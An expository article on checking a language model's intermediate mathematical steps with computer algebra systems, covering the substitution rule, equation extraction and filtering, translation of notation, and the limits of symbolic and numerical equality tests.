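# Checking a model's intermediate mathematical results with computer algebra, and what a passed check leaves unproved

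## Intermediate results, computer algebra and the substitution rule

When a large language model answers a mathematical question much harder than arithmetic, it usually writes out a derivation, which is several lines of prose and equations that end in an answer. An intermediate result is any expression or equation the model states before that answer. Many intermediate results are formulas that software can test. The usual tool is a computer algebra system, a program such as SymPy, Maple or Mathematica that can manipulate formulas exactly instead of only calculating with decimal numbers.

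Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026), in *Catch It Where It Happens*, built a program that checks a model's equations while the model is still writing. It extracts each equation from the text and tests it with SymPy, which takes 22 to 25 milliseconds of processor time per check. When an equation fails, the program deletes whatever came after it, adds a short note that the two sides disagree, and lets the model continue from there. On 2,700 easy-to-intermediate problems from ASyMOB, a benchmark of symbolic mathematics, the share of correct answers rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for the most accurate of three models, and by 1.4 and 3.0 percentage points for the other two. But the program tests each equation without considering the problem or the earlier lines, so a model that misreads the question and then calculates correctly can pass every test.

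Take the integral of x³e^(x²) from x = 0 to x = 2. A model's derivation might run like this:

1. Let u = x², so du = 2x dx.
2. Then x³e^(x²) dx = ½ue^u du, and as x goes from 0 to 2, u goes from 0 to 4.
3. Hence ∫₀² x³e^(x²) dx = ½ ∫₀⁴ ue^u du.
4. Integrating by parts, ∫ ue^u du = (u − 1)e^u + C.
5. The integral is therefore ½(3e⁴ + 1) ≈ 82.397.

The integrand is the function under the integral sign, here x³e^(x²). An antiderivative is a function whose derivative is the integrand. Line 4 gives an antiderivative for ue^u, where C is an arbitrary constant. Everything before the value in line 5 is an intermediate result, and all five lines are correct.

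### What a computer algebra system does

Ordinary programming languages calculate with decimals. Drexel's course page *Sympy* gives the example of the square root of 8, for which Python's built-in function returns 2.8284271247461903. This is an approximation, since no finite decimal equals √8. A computer algebra system keeps √8 exact and rounds only on request. It also works with letters that have no value yet. Scientific Python Lectures' *Sympy* notes that SymPy, unlike other such systems, requires the user to declare those letters first.

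Checking a derivation mostly involves differentiating, simplifying, integrating and evaluating to many digits. A short SymPy session applies all four operations to the second half of the derivation above.

```
>>> from sympy import symbols, exp, diff, simplify, integrate
>>> u = symbols('u')
>>> diff((u - 1)*exp(u), u)
(u - 1)*exp(u) + exp(u)
>>> simplify(diff((u - 1)*exp(u), u) - u*exp(u))
0
>>> value = integrate(u*exp(u), (u, 0, 4))/2
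>>> value
1/2 + 3*exp(4)/2
>>> value.evalf(20)
82.397225049716358617
```

The first command after the set-up differentiates the antiderivative from line 4. The next subtracts the integrand ue^u from that derivative and simplifies the difference to zero, which confirms line 4. A difference that does not simplify to zero is harder to interpret, because no procedure settles every such comparison. Then `integrate` computes the exact integral from 0 to 4, and `evalf` evaluates half of it to 20 digits.

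Integration is harder for the software than differentiation, which follows fixed rules and always finishes. According to SymPy's *Integrals* documentation, the program tries a series of integration algorithms in order until one produces an answer. If none does, SymPy returns the integral unevaluated. This does not prove that no formula exists, because SymPy implements only part of the Risch algorithm, the general method for deciding whether one does. The implemented part is enough in some cases. For instance, it proves that e^(−x²) has no antiderivative made of elementary functions (powers, exponentials, logarithms, trigonometric functions and combinations of them). Checking a model's proposed antiderivative is easier than finding one, because it only requires differentiating the proposed answer and comparing the result with the original integrand.

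### The substitution rule

A substitution is a change of variable in an integral, such as u = x². The standard rule, as ETSU's *Calculus 1* (course notes from East Tennessee State University) gives it, has two conditions: g must have a continuous derivative g′ from x = a to x = b, endpoints included, and f must be continuous over all the values that g takes there. Under those conditions,

the integral of f(g(x))·g′(x) from x = a to x = b equals the integral of f(u) from u = g(a) to u = g(b).

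To prove the substitution rule, let F be an antiderivative of f. By the chain rule, the derivative of F(g(x)) is f(g(x))·g′(x), which is the integrand on the left. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, both sides then equal F(g(b)) − F(g(a)).

In the example, g(x) = x² and g′(x) = 2x. The function f must satisfy f(x²)·2x = x³e^(x²), and f(u) = ½ue^u works because ½x²e^(x²)·2x = x³e^(x²). Both conditions hold, since 2x and ½ue^u are continuous everywhere. The limits become g(0) = 0 and g(2) = 4. A model that keeps the old limits, 0 and 2, has written a different integral. Integration by parts turns ∫ ue^u du into ue^u − ∫ e^u du, or (u − 1)e^u. This is 3e⁴ at u = 4 and −1 at u = 0, so with the factor ½ in f, the integral is (3e⁴ + 1)/2, or about 82.397.

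In this direction, g need not be one-to-one, though students often learn that it must be (that is, that no two values of x may give the same u). If the same integral starts at x = −1 instead of 0, x² falls from 1 to 0 and then rises to 4, and the rule still gives half the integral of ue^u from 1 to 4, which is 3e⁴/2, or about 81.897. This is correct because x³e^(x²) is an odd function, so its integral from −1 to 1 is zero and only the part from 1 to 2 contributes.

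The substitution rule also holds under weaker conditions than continuity. Sarić (2025), in *The General Change of Variable Formula for the Riemann Integral*, proves it for any differentiable g, monotonic or not, provided that g′ and f are Riemann integrable, meaning that for each function the upper and lower sums of rectangles approach the same value. The textbook theorem therefore doesn't cover a derivation in which f has a jump, but the jump doesn't make the derivation wrong.

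The substitution rule does require some conditions, though. Jiří Lebl's textbook section *Fundamental theorem of calculus* gives the example of the integral of ln|x|/x from −1 to 1, which does not exist as a Riemann integral because the integrand is unbounded near x = 0. Substituting u = ln|x|, whose derivative is 1/x, turns the integrand into u and both limits into ln 1 = 0, for an apparent answer of 0. The substitution is invalid because ln|x| is undefined at x = 0, but a check of the formulas alone would confirm that du/dx = 1/x and pass.

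Whether the substitution is one-to-one matters again when someone solves for x in terms of u. If u = x², then x = √u or x = −√u, and each of these is called a branch. The running example requires no choice of branch, because x³ dx = x² · x dx = u · ½ du, which contains no x. The integral of x² from −1 to 1, which equals 2/3, does require a choice, because x² dx = ½x du still contains x. Replacing x with √u over the whole interval gives an integral from u = 1 to u = 1, which is zero. Splitting the interval at 0 and using −√u on the left half and √u on the right gives the correct value of 1/3 for each half.

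SymPy's `transform` command carries out a change of variable, and its documentation includes a pair of examples. Applied to the integral of x·cos(x² − 1) from 0 to 1 with u = x² − 1, the command returns the integral of ½cos(u) from −1 to 0. Without the leading x, it stops with an error, because x = ±√(u + 1) and the sign does not cancel. A person would choose the positive root, since x is never negative between 0 and 1. The error means that the command did not find a unique new integrand, and it is not evidence against the substitution.

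### Substitution and plugging in

The word "substitution" has a second, confusing use in this subject. Programmers also use it for putting a number in place of a variable, which is better called plugging in. SymPy's tutorial page *Basic Operations* defines substitution as replacing every instance of something in an expression with something else. The first use it gives for the command, `subs`, is evaluating an expression at a point, such as plugging x = 0 into cos(x) + 1 to get 2. Elimelech and colleagues also mean plugged-in numbers when they write that their checker evaluates both sides of an equation at "sampled substitutions".

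Substituting a value into an integrand is different from changing the variable of an integral. Setting x = 1 in x³e^(x²) gives e, the integrand's value at that point. The substitution u = x² rewrites the integrand, accounts for the factor du/dx and changes the limits, leaving the integral's value the same. SymPy's `subs` only replaces expressions. If it replaces x² − 1 with u in x·cos(x² − 1), it returns x·cos(u), which still contains x and has no derivative factor or limits. Changing the variable of an integral requires a separate command, such as `transform` in SymPy or the Mathematica command documented in Wolfram's *IntegrateChangeVariables*. An audit log entry that reads "substitution checked" could therefore mean that someone tested a change of variable, or only that two expressions agreed at x = 1.

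### Four questions behind the word "verified"

"Verified" is even more ambiguous. People may call a derivation verified when the answer to any one of four questions is yes, and they often assume that the answers to the others are yes too.

Line 4 of the derivation is true, and it can be checked without the other lines. "Let u = x²" is neither true nor false, since it only introduces a name. Other equations hold in the setting where they appear but fail outside it. For example, √(x²) = x is correct for x between 0 and 2 but wrong for every negative x. A checker that ignores the setting may reject such an equation, and Elimelech and colleagues list false alarms of this kind among the limitations of their method.

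A true equation need not follow from the line before it. If a model inserted sin²x + cos²x = 1 between lines 2 and 3 of a derivation, the equation would pass any test of truth but contribute nothing. A line can also follow correctly from a false one. Checking whether a line follows therefore requires both lines and the rule that is supposed to connect them. Physics Derivation Graph's *a single step fully verified using SymPy and Lean* (2025) checks the step from T = 1/f (the period of an oscillation is one over its frequency) to fT = 1, using the rule "multiply both sides by f". The SymPy check multiplies each side of the first equation by f, subtracts the corresponding side of the second, and accepts the step if both differences simplify to zero, which they do. The post also states the step in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The Lean version needs the extra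 hypothesis that f is not zero, a condition SymPy did not record when it cancelled f against 1/f.

Whether the final answer is correct depends only on the original problem and the last line, so a correct answer does not guarantee that the lines between are true, nor does a wrong one guarantee that a check will fail. In the experiments of Elimelech and colleagues, the checker found a failing equation in 22% to 72% of the wrong answers that the models gave without intervention, depending on the model. In the remaining 28% to 78%, no check failed. Correct answers also contained flagged equations. For the most accurate model, the checker flagged at least 53% of answers, while 62.4% of the model's uninterrupted answers were correct. Those shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 15% of the answers were correct despite containing a flagged equation. The model may have corrected its error a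 few lines later, the error may not have affected the result, or the flag may have been a false alarm. The totals are not enough to distinguish these cases.

A passed check does not show that the written steps produced the answer. If a model prints all five lines above and they pass every test, it might have reached 82.397 through those lines, or it might have reproduced the value from a similar problem in its training data and written the derivation alongside it. The text would be the same in both cases, so no algebra performed on it can distinguish them. To distinguish them, we would need to know whether the answer would have been different if the steps had been. This may not matter to someone who only needs the value of the integral, but it matters to anyone who reads the derivation as a record of how the model got there. The interventions by Elimelech and colleagues provide indirect evidence.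 Among flagged answers, accuracy was 6.0 to 10.2 percentage points higher when their program interrupted the model and appended its correction, so text already on the page can change what the model writes next. However, that text came from outside the model and was inserted at a point of failure, so the result does not show how far an answer depends on the model's own lines when nobody interferes.

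## Turning a written step into a computer test

Before software can test a line such as "let u = x², so du = 2x dx", a person or a program has to find the equation in the text, decide what kind of statement it is, rewrite it as code and add the conditions from the surrounding words. Mistakes at these stages often produce no error message, because the resulting code is a valid test of a different claim.

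### Finding and splitting the equations

The real-time checker that Elimelech and colleagues built checks text as it arrives. After each new chunk, it scans everything since the last complete formula with regular expressions (text search patterns) and picks out any equation the model has just finished. This requires no second model or special format, but it finds only what the model wrote as an equation. Line 5 of the running example gives the answer in a sentence, "The integral is therefore ½(3e⁴ + 1)", which a pattern for equations will not match because it uses "is" instead of an equals sign.

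Models often write chains such as a = b = c, which the checker splits into a = b and b = c. Greiner-Petter, Cohl and colleagues (2022) followed the same rule in *Comparative Verification of the Digital Library of Mathematical Functions*, when they tested the formulas of a large US government reference work in Maple and Mathematica. Splitting the chain this way skips the direct comparison of a with c. This loses nothing if both equations hold exactly. But if the software cannot evaluate b, it can test neither equation, even when comparing a with c would have been easy.

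Formulas with plus-or-minus signs also need to be split. The library's formula i^(±i) = e^(∓π/2) contains two claims, one for the upper signs and one for the lower. A program that mismatched the signs would test i^i = e^(π/2), which is false, and wrongly report an error in the library.

### Identities, definitions and conditions

An equals sign can state that two expressions always agree, introduce a name, or set a condition to solve. Only the first use can be tested as an equality. If a line defines u by writing "u = x²", it cannot be wrong, but a checker that treated it as an identity and substituted unrelated numbers for u and x would report an error.

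To avoid such false alarms, Elimelech and colleagues filter the equations before testing them. Their program drops an equation if it is trivially short, if one side is a single symbol, or if the two sides contain different free symbols (letters that still need a value). The last filter removes conditions such as x² + 2x + 1 = 0, which has x on one side only. Elimelech and colleagues acknowledge that the filters are rough. The last one also drops the identity sin²x + cos²x = 1, and it would drop the false claim (x + 1)² − x² − 2x = 2. The condition x² = 2x + 3 has x on both sides, so it passes the filters but fails the test, even though it is a legitimate step when a model is solving for x.

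The table below applies the filters to the running example, treating dx and du as single symbols. Its results are deduced from the published rules, and the paper does not report them.

| Equation | Free symbols, left | Free symbols, right | Effect of the filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| u = x² | u | x | drop: bare symbol |
| du = 2x dx | du | x, dx | drop: bare symbol |
| x³e^(x²) dx = ½ue^u du | x, dx | u, du | drop: different symbols |
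| ∫₀² x³e^(x²) dx = ½ ∫₀⁴ ue^u du | none | none | keep |
| ∫ ue^u du = (u − 1)e^u + C | u | u, C | drop: different symbols |

The checker also skips the shorter equation x³ dx = ½u du, because it has x and dx on the left and u and du on the right. The lines that carry out the substitution therefore go untested. The checker can still test the equation between the two definite integrals, provided the parser recognises x and u as integration variables, because each side is then just a number. Suppose the model had written du = x dx, forgetting the 2. The first two lines would still go untested, but the equation between the integrals would fail, with 82.397 on the left and 164.794 on the right. The checker would catch the mistake two lines late and prompt the model to redo the line with the integrals, leaving the wrong du in the text above.

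Without limits of integration, even that protection is lost. A model could write u = x², du = x dx, ∫ x³e^(x²) dx = ∫ ue^u du, ∫ ue^u du = (u − 1)e^u + C and finally ∫ x³e^(x²) dx = (x² − 1)e^(x²) + C. The answer is twice what it should be, yet the filters drop all five equations. The first two have a bare symbol on one side, the third has x on the left and u on the right, and the last two contain the constant C. Naming the integral has a similar effect, since "I = ½(3e⁴ + 1)" looks like a definition of I. It is unclear how often this happens. Integrals make up 30 of the 100 original problems in ASyMOB, the benchmark that Elimelech and colleagues used, but their paper does not break its results down by topic.

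A checker could substitute definitions into the formulas that use them instead of discarding them. Greiner-Petter and colleagues did this where the library recorded that one formula defined a symbol in another. In one group of equations, their program replaced every ζ with ⅔z^(3/2) before testing. In the running example, replacing u with x² and du with 2x dx would leave only x and dx on both sides of line 2, so the line could be tested. The library came with machine-readable records of its symbols, but a program reading a model's derivation would have to build that record itself and detect if the model later used u for something else.

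Physics Derivation Graph has each step labelled with the rule it applies, so there is no need to guess the rule. One short function can then check every step labelled "multiply both sides by", but somebody has to supply the labels.

### Translating the notation

Most models write formulas in LaTeX, a typesetting language that records how a formula looks but not always what it means. *Neural Machine Translation for Mathematical Formulae* (2023) tested this by exporting expressions from Mathematica to LaTeX and importing them again. Importing caused an error for 11.5% of the expressions, and only 3.1% of those imported without an error matched the original exactly. The rest may still have been mathematically equal to the originals, but a checker can't assume that it has recovered what the writer meant.

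The words around a formula may determine its meaning. *Methods and Tools to Advance the Retrieval of Mathematical Knowledge* (2023) describes LaCASt, the translator that Greiner-Petter and colleagues used, and gives the example of π(n). In number theory this usually means the number of primes up to n, but a program that doesn't use the context may translate it as π times n. Suppose a model outputs π(2n) = 2π(n). This is false for the number of primes, since there are four primes up to 10 and three up to 5, but it passes the check if π(n) is mistranslated as π times n, because the equation is then true.

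Greiner-Petter and colleagues found a false pass of this sort in their own results. The library states that the second derivative of f is the derivative of its first derivative, and it writes f without its argument x. LaCASt treated f as an ordinary variable. Mathematica then differentiated something that did not depend on x, got zero on both sides and confirmed the formula. The formula happens to be true, but the same misreading would confirm false ones. With u = x², the claim that d²u/dx² = du/dx is false, because the left side is 2 and the right side is 2x. SymPy accepts it if nobody has told the program what u is:

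```
>>> from sympy import symbols, diff
>>> x, u = symbols('x u')
>>> diff(u, x, 2) - diff(u, x)
0
>>> diff(x**2, x, 2) - diff(x**2, x)
2 - 2*x
```

Mistranslation can also make a correct step fail the test. If a parser treats the e in e^(x²) as a variable and substitutes 3 for it, the correct derivative 2xe^(x²) fails, because the derivative of 3^(x²) has an extra factor of ln 3. A parser must also decide where a sum or integral ends. In "the sum from n = 1 to 3 of c + 2", the 2 may belong inside the sum or after it, so with c = 1 the total is either 9 or 5. LaCASt includes a later term only if that term or the next one contains the summation index.

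An outright failure to translate is less dangerous because it is visible. *ASyMOB* (Shalyt, Elimelech and Kaminer, 2025) used SymPy's LaTeX parser in grading models' final answers. When the parser failed, in about 9% of cases, a language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, translated the answer instead. Gemini received only the extracted formula and did not judge whether it was correct, but it could still return valid code for the wrong formula. The real-time checker calls no second model, so a formula it cannot translate goes untested.

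### Adding the conditions

A test that omits a condition can reject a correct step, such as √(x²) = x when x is known to be nonnegative. For example, ASyMOB's symbolic problems include an instruction to assume that the added parameters are real and positive, but the real-time checker doesn't receive that instruction.

Adding too strong a condition can let a false step pass. If x runs from −1 to 2 and the tester declares x positive, √(x²) = x passes, although it fails for negative x, a third of the interval. The test has confirmed a narrower claim than the derivation needs.

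Greiner-Petter and colleagues automated this stage by collecting the conditions attached to each formula and to the functions in it. For one formula with two variables, their ten standard test values gave 100 combinations, of which 25 met all the conditions. Sometimes the collected conditions contradicted each other. One formula contained the gamma function of iy, with y real, and the program added the condition that iy have a positive real part. No real y satisfies this, so no test values remained. A checker written in Python needs a guard against this case, because Python's `all` function returns `True` for an empty list, and a program that uses it to check that every test succeeded will report a pass after running none.

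### Running the test and recording the outcome

Once the code and conditions are in place, the system either simplifies the difference between the two sides to zero or compares their values at sampled numbers. The real-time checker uses sampled numbers and returns one of four outcomes: holds, fails, not evaluable or timeout. "Holds" means only that the two sides matched at those numbers. An audit log should also list the equations that the filters dropped, or readers will assume they passed.

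A failed test needs investigation, because the model's step may still be correct. Greiner-Petter and colleagues tested a reference work that experts had edited and proofread for years, so nearly all its formulas should have passed. Mathematica confirmed 1,235 of 4,713 translated formulas by simplification. Of 3,474 others tested numerically, 784 passed, 1,784 failed and 655 ran out of time. The researchers traced most of the failures to missing conditions and to differences in which branch of a function the software uses. Inspecting the failures also uncovered real errors, including several bugs in Mathematica and, in an earlier project, a wrong sign in the reference work.

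Rounding is a simpler source of false alarms. ASyMOB's grading procedure, which the real-time checker follows, treats two values as equal if they differ by less than 0.002%. The line ½(3e⁴ + 1) = 82.397 passes. If the model rounds to 82.4 instead, the difference is about 0.003% and the line fails.

The log should include the model's original line, the code that ran, the conditions and the outcome. If it has only the code and the word "holds", readers can't tell whether the test matched the claim.

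### Checking while the model writes

After a failed check, Elimelech and colleagues' program adds a note worded as if the model had written it. The note contains the two values that disagree and a promise to redo the step, but not the correct formula. The program interrupts at most three times per question.

Each of the three models answered the 2,700 problems five times without the checker and five times with it. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download their parameters.

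| | Qwen3-30B | Gemma-4-12B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without checker | 62.4% | 45.2% | 23.4% |
| Correct answers with checker | 68.0% | 48.2% | 24.8% |
| Problems right all five times, without and with | 796, 958 | 428, 451 | 254, 255 |
| Answers interrupted at least once | 53.1% | 41.5% | 21.8% |
| Gain among flagged answers, in percentage points | 10.2 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Processor time per check | 24.6 ms | 24.7 ms | 22.1 ms |

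The gains of 1.4 to 5.6 percentage points meant 1.8% to 14.9% fewer wrong answers. Answers were 6% to 7% longer, and nearly all of the added text was the models' reworking after a correction. An interruption deleted only 1.4 to 15.6 tokens on average (the word fragments in which models produce text).

To see where the gains came from, the researchers ran the same detection rule over the finished answers from the runs without the checker, so they could compare flagged answers from both sets of runs. Accuracy was higher with the checker among flagged answers and about the same among unflagged ones, as expected if the interruptions caused the improvement. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the net gain came from problems that the model could already solve some of the time, in one, two or three of four other attempts.

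The experiment does not show why the interruptions helped, because it had no comparison in which the program interrupted at random or objected to a correct equation. Part of the gain might come from prompting the model to look again, whether or not the equation was wrong. The paper also does not report how many interruptions were false alarms.

The checker could not help with wrong answers in which it found no failing equation. Of the wrong answers it flagged in runs without intervention, 21% to 51% came out right when it intervened, depending on the model. Some may have come out right by chance, since the models often gave different answers to the same problem. Elimelech and colleagues write that the checker misses mistakes for reasons that include errors in prose, failed extraction, timeouts and the limits of testing with sampled numbers. They suggest training models to write more intermediate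 claims in a testable form, much as chip designers add circuits solely to make a chip easier to test.

It is uncertain whether stronger models would gain as much. In this experiment the most accurate model gained the most, partly because the checker flagged more of its answers. But when Shalyt and colleagues let earlier models run code on ASyMOB, GPT-4o's score rose from 16.8% to 35.3%, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78.5% to 69.5%. Running code is a different kind of help from an automatic checker, but the result suggests that outside computation may not help every model.

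### Fixed rules or a test written by a model

Fixed extraction rules take little compute and give the same result each time, and an auditor can work out in advance what they will miss, as with the substitution lines above. A language model can handle much of what they miss, such as treating C as an arbitrary constant, carrying u = x² forward, or turning "the integral is therefore" into an equation. But it can also misinterpret the step, write a test that cannot fail, or correct a mistake while translating it. If the derivation says du = x dx and the model writes `2*x` instead of `x`, the test passes and the error stays in the derivation.

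In *SymCode*, Bagheri Nezhad, Li and Agrawal (2025) had models solve whole problems by writing a SymPy script, including assertions that stop the script if a condition fails. They prompted the models to declare their assumptions about each symbol and to substitute solutions back into the original equations. Of the errors GPT-5-nano made on competition problems, 56.2% came from misinterpreting the problem and 31.3% from misusing SymPy's commands, though the sample was small, since the model missed at most 23 of 60 problems. A script based on a misreading can still run without an error and pass assertions that test only the misread problem. The paper also warns that a script may finish without an error because its assertions are weak or sit in code that never runs.

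Writing the test before the model produces its answer keeps the test from being fitted to a particular mistake. *interwhen* (2026) generates its checking programs in advance from the rules of the task, then runs them while the model works. This approach suits tasks with fixed rules better than open-ended derivations, where nobody knows beforehand which substitution the model will choose.

*VeryTrace* (Zhong, Tanriverdi and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model first extracts the facts, assumptions and constraints from the problem without seeing the solution, so that it cannot leave out a constraint because the solution breaks it. It then translates the solution into labelled steps, each listing the earlier steps on which it depends. A COMPUTE step contains an expression that software can evaluate and compare with the claimed result. An ASSUME step states a premise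 from the problem, and a DEDUCE step states an inference from earlier claims. A language model judges whether the claims in these last two kinds of step are justified.

In the running example, evaluating ½(3e⁴ + 1) is naturally a COMPUTE step. Changing the integral from x to u looks more like a DEDUCE step, unless the translator writes out the derivative and the new limits as calculations. So the substitution could again miss the mechanical test, this time because a model judges it rather than because a filter drops it. If an audit reports both kinds of step as "verified", readers can't tell which steps were tested mechanically and which were judged by a model.

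How much software can check depends heavily on the subject. On 30 problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, software handled 80.7% of the COMPUTE checks and a language model judged the rest. On CLUTRR, a test of reasoning about family relationships, software handled 2.8%. When Zhong and colleagues replaced all the mechanical checks with a model's judgment, accuracy on AIME fell from 90.0% to 83.3%. That difference is two problems, too few to give a good estimate of the effect's size, though accuracy also fell by 5 to 7 percentage points on the larger of their robot-planning tasks.

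Zhong and colleagues also tested the verifier alone on solutions to grade-school word problems. It accepted 9.7% of the wrong solutions and rejected 11.4% of the correct ones. These rates combine errors in translation, calculation and judgment, so they do not show how many wrong solutions passed because of a faulty translation.

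## Testing whether two expressions are equal

A computer algebra system can test whether two expressions are equal by simplifying their difference or by comparing their values at sampled numbers. These methods can fail in different ways, so a pass means something different for each.

### Simplifying the difference

SymPy's tutorial recommends testing whether two expressions are equal by subtracting one from the other and simplifying the result. In its example, (x + 1)² − (x² + 2x + 1) simplifies to 0, so the two expressions are equal. However, (x + 1)² − (x² − 2x + 1) simplifies to 4x, which is not zero at x = 1, so those two expressions are not equal for all x.

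The leftover is often harder to read than 4x. It may be a nonzero function, or zero in a form that the software's rules cannot reduce. Wolfram Research's documentation gives the example of erf(log 4 + 2 log sin(π/8)) − erf(log(2 − √2)), where erf is a standard function from statistics. Mathematica's `Equal` command cannot determine whether this is zero and returns the equation unevaluated. It is zero, because 4 sin²(π/8) = 2 − √2, so the two inputs to erf are equal. A failure to simplify therefore does not disprove an equation. Disproving it requires finding a point where the difference is not zero.

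Simplification can miss many equalities. For *Exhaustive Symbolic Integration*, Desmond (2026) generated every formula up to a certain length from a small set of operations, simplified each with SymPy and removed the duplicates. When the operations included exponentials and logarithms, 319,128 formulas remained. A numerical comparison then found only 222,838 distinct ones, so about 30% were duplicates that simplification had missed. Some of these may be equal only for positive x, because Desmond plugged in only positive numbers. With sines and cosines instead of exponentials and logarithms, about 4% of the remaining formulas were missed duplicates.

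Programs also report undecided cases in different ways. On the mailing list for Maxima, another computer algebra system, David S. (2025) explained that its equality test returns "true" if the difference simplifies to 0, "false" if it simplifies to a nonzero constant, and "unknown" otherwise. A difference of 4x is therefore "unknown", although it disproves the identity. Mathematica's older `ZeroQ` command had no "unknown" result. According to Wolfram Research's *ZeroQ* page, "False" could simply mean that the built-in rules had not settled the question. An auditor who counted every "False" as a mistake by the model would report false alarms.

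Two expressions can differ at some points even if their difference simplifies to 0. For example, the difference between (x² − 1)/(x − 1) and x + 1 simplifies to 0, but the fraction is undefined at x = 1.

### Comparing values

In the numerical method, the software evaluates both sides at chosen points and accepts the equation if the values agree within a tolerance. One clear disagreement disproves an identity, but agreement may be a coincidence no matter how many points are tested.

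| Outcome | Simplifying the difference | Comparing values |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | The sides are equal under the declared assumptions, except perhaps where a cancelled denominator is zero | The sides are close at the points tested |
| Failure | The leftover is nonzero at some permitted point, so the identity is false | The sides differ at a permitted point, so the identity is false if the arithmetic was accurate |
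| Undecided | The leftover might be zero in disguise | The software could not calculate a value, or ran out of time |

SymPy's `equals` command combines the two methods by simplifying first and then testing numerically, according to a 2012 mailing-list thread, *what does Equal and == do in sympy*. The thread adds that `equals` may return `None` for an expression that is zero but will not simplify to zero. A result of `True` can also be wrong. Meurer, in *Mathematical equality of objects or expression in SymPy*, points out that random numerical testing does not prove two expressions equal. Wolfram Research's *PossibleZeroQ* (2007) describes a similar Mathematica command as "quick but not always accurate". That command may return `True` for a number that is only close to zero.

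Some numbers are very close indeed. For example, e^(π√163) is not an integer, but it differs from 262,537,412,640,768,744 by only about 7.5 × 10⁻¹³.

The choice of tolerance matters far more often than coincidences like that one. ASyMOB's 0.002% relative tolerance would accept e¹² as the integral of e^x from 0 to 12. The correct value is e¹² − 1, but e¹² is about 162,755, so leaving out the 1 changes it by only 0.0006%. An absolute tolerance can instead accept wrong answers when both values are small. If the test accepts any difference below 0.001, then e^(−x) = 2e^(−x) passes at x = 8, where the two sides are about 0.0003 and 0.0007.

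Rounding can also make a true identity fail a numerical check. The expressions (1 − cos x)/x² and 2 sin²(x/2)/x² are equal wherever x is not zero. At x = 10⁻⁸, ordinary 16-digit arithmetic rounds cos x to exactly 1, so the first expression evaluates to 0 and the second to 0.5. Calculating with 50 digits removes the discrepancy.

### What no program can decide

In 1968 the mathematician Daniel Richardson proved that no program can correctly determine, for every expression in a certain class, whether it equals zero for all x. The class consists of expressions built from x, the rational numbers, π and ln 2 using addition, subtraction, multiplication and the sine, exponential and absolute-value functions, which can be nested, as in sin(e^x).

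The theorem does not imply that any particular equation in a derivation is unprovable, and simplification works well for most common expressions. The difficulty is confirming equality. These functions are continuous, so if two of them differ anywhere, a program that keeps testing more points at higher precision will eventually find a difference. If they are equal, the program will run forever, and agreement at the points it has tested will never prove equality.

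For some narrower classes of expression, a program can always decide whether two expressions are equal. To compare two polynomials, it expands both and compares the coefficients. It can compare fractions of polynomials the same way after putting them over a common denominator. Equality is also decidable for explicit algebraic numbers, such as √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6), which are equal. Mathematica's `PossibleZeroQ` may use approximations even for these numbers, unless the user selects the option for exact methods.

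Line 4 of the running example also falls into a decidable class. Its check compares (u − 1)e^u + e^u with ue^u, which are both polynomials in u and e^u. Such a polynomial is zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero, so a program can treat e^u as a second variable and compare coefficients.

### Random points and polynomials

For polynomials, the Schwartz–Zippel lemma can provide a guarantee for a numerical test. *Simple generators of rational function fields* (2026) gives the lemma in its standard form. Let f be a nonzero polynomial of degree d in any number of variables, and draw a value for each variable independently and uniformly from a finite set S. The probability that f equals zero at the resulting point is at most d/|S|, where |S| is the number of values in S.

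With one variable, the bound holds because a nonzero polynomial of degree d has at most d roots, so at most d of the values in S can give zero. Induction on the number of variables extends the bound to the general case, where the degree of a term is the sum of its exponents, so x³y² has degree 3 + 2 = 5.

Suppose a model's equation is wrong and the difference between its sides is a polynomial of degree 10. If the checker draws each value from 1,000 possibilities, the wrong equation passes one test with probability at most 10/1,000, or 1%. It passes three independent tests with probability at most 0.01³, or one in a million. These are upper bounds on the chance that a wrong equation passes. The chance that an equation which passed is wrong also depends on how often the model makes mistakes.

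The bound requires exact arithmetic, since a tolerance would count small nonzero values as zero. It also requires a set S much larger than the degree. In their library comparison, Greiner-Petter and colleagues gave integer variables such as n only the values 1, 2 and 3. The false identity n³ + 11n = 6n² + 6 holds at all three, where both sides equal 12, 30 and 60 respectively. It first fails at n = 4, where the left side is 108 and the right side is 102.

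### Testing at x = 1

A check at fixed points has no such probability, because a given error either shows up at those points or it doesn't. *Sketchpad* (Mohsenvand, 2026) describes a system in which a small vision-language model does pencil-and-paper arithmetic one column at a time, and an ordinary program organises those calculations into algebra. Before returning an expanded polynomial, the program evaluates the original and the expansion at x = 1 and compares the results.

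Every power of x equals 1 at x = 1, so the test compares the sums of the coefficients. It catches a single wrong coefficient, which changes the sum, but misses errors that cancel. The correct expansion of (x + 1)(x + 3) is x² + 4x + 3, but x² + 5x + 2 also equals 8 at x = 1. When the program collects terms in an equation with several variables, it substitutes 1 for all of them, so it would also accept a change from 2x + 3y to 3x + 2y.

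A stricter mode evaluates expansions at −1, 0, 1 and 2. If neither polynomial has degree above 3, agreement at these four points proves them equal, because a nonzero difference could have at most three roots. An error can still pass when the degree is 4 or higher. An expansion that is wrong by x⁴ − 2x³ − x² + 2x agrees with the correct one at all four points.

Mohsenvand tested the checks by deliberately introducing errors. The checks rejected all 200 wrong roots inserted into answers to equations. In another 200 runs, Mohsenvand corrupted one arithmetic result per run, and the checks rejected 185. In the other 15, the corruption had not changed the answer. When the program evaluated polynomials at points instead of following textbook steps, the checks rejected all 200 wrong roots and 173 of the 200 runs with a corrupted result. The stricter mode gave the same rejection rates. But these figures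 are little evidence of how well the checks catch errors that cancel, because each run contained only one corrupted result, and a test at x = 1 works best against single errors.

### Functions other than polynomials

The Schwartz–Zippel bound depends on a polynomial's degree, so it does not apply to most functions, which have no degree. The false identity sin(πx) = 0 holds at every integer, so it would pass every time if the checker drew x from the integers 1 to 1,000.

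Drawing decimals instead of integers avoids that problem. In Desmond's numerical comparison, the program evaluated each formula to 50 digits at 60 random values of x between 0.2 and 5, rounded the results to 10 digits, and treated formulas with identical results as equal. Desmond argues that the difference between two distinct analytic functions (roughly, smooth functions that a power series describes near every point) has only isolated zeros, so a random point is very unlikely to land on one. Desmond puts the chance of a false match at about 10⁻¹⁰ per point, or below 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ for all 60, but adds that for any one fixed set of points this is a typical expectation, not a guarantee.

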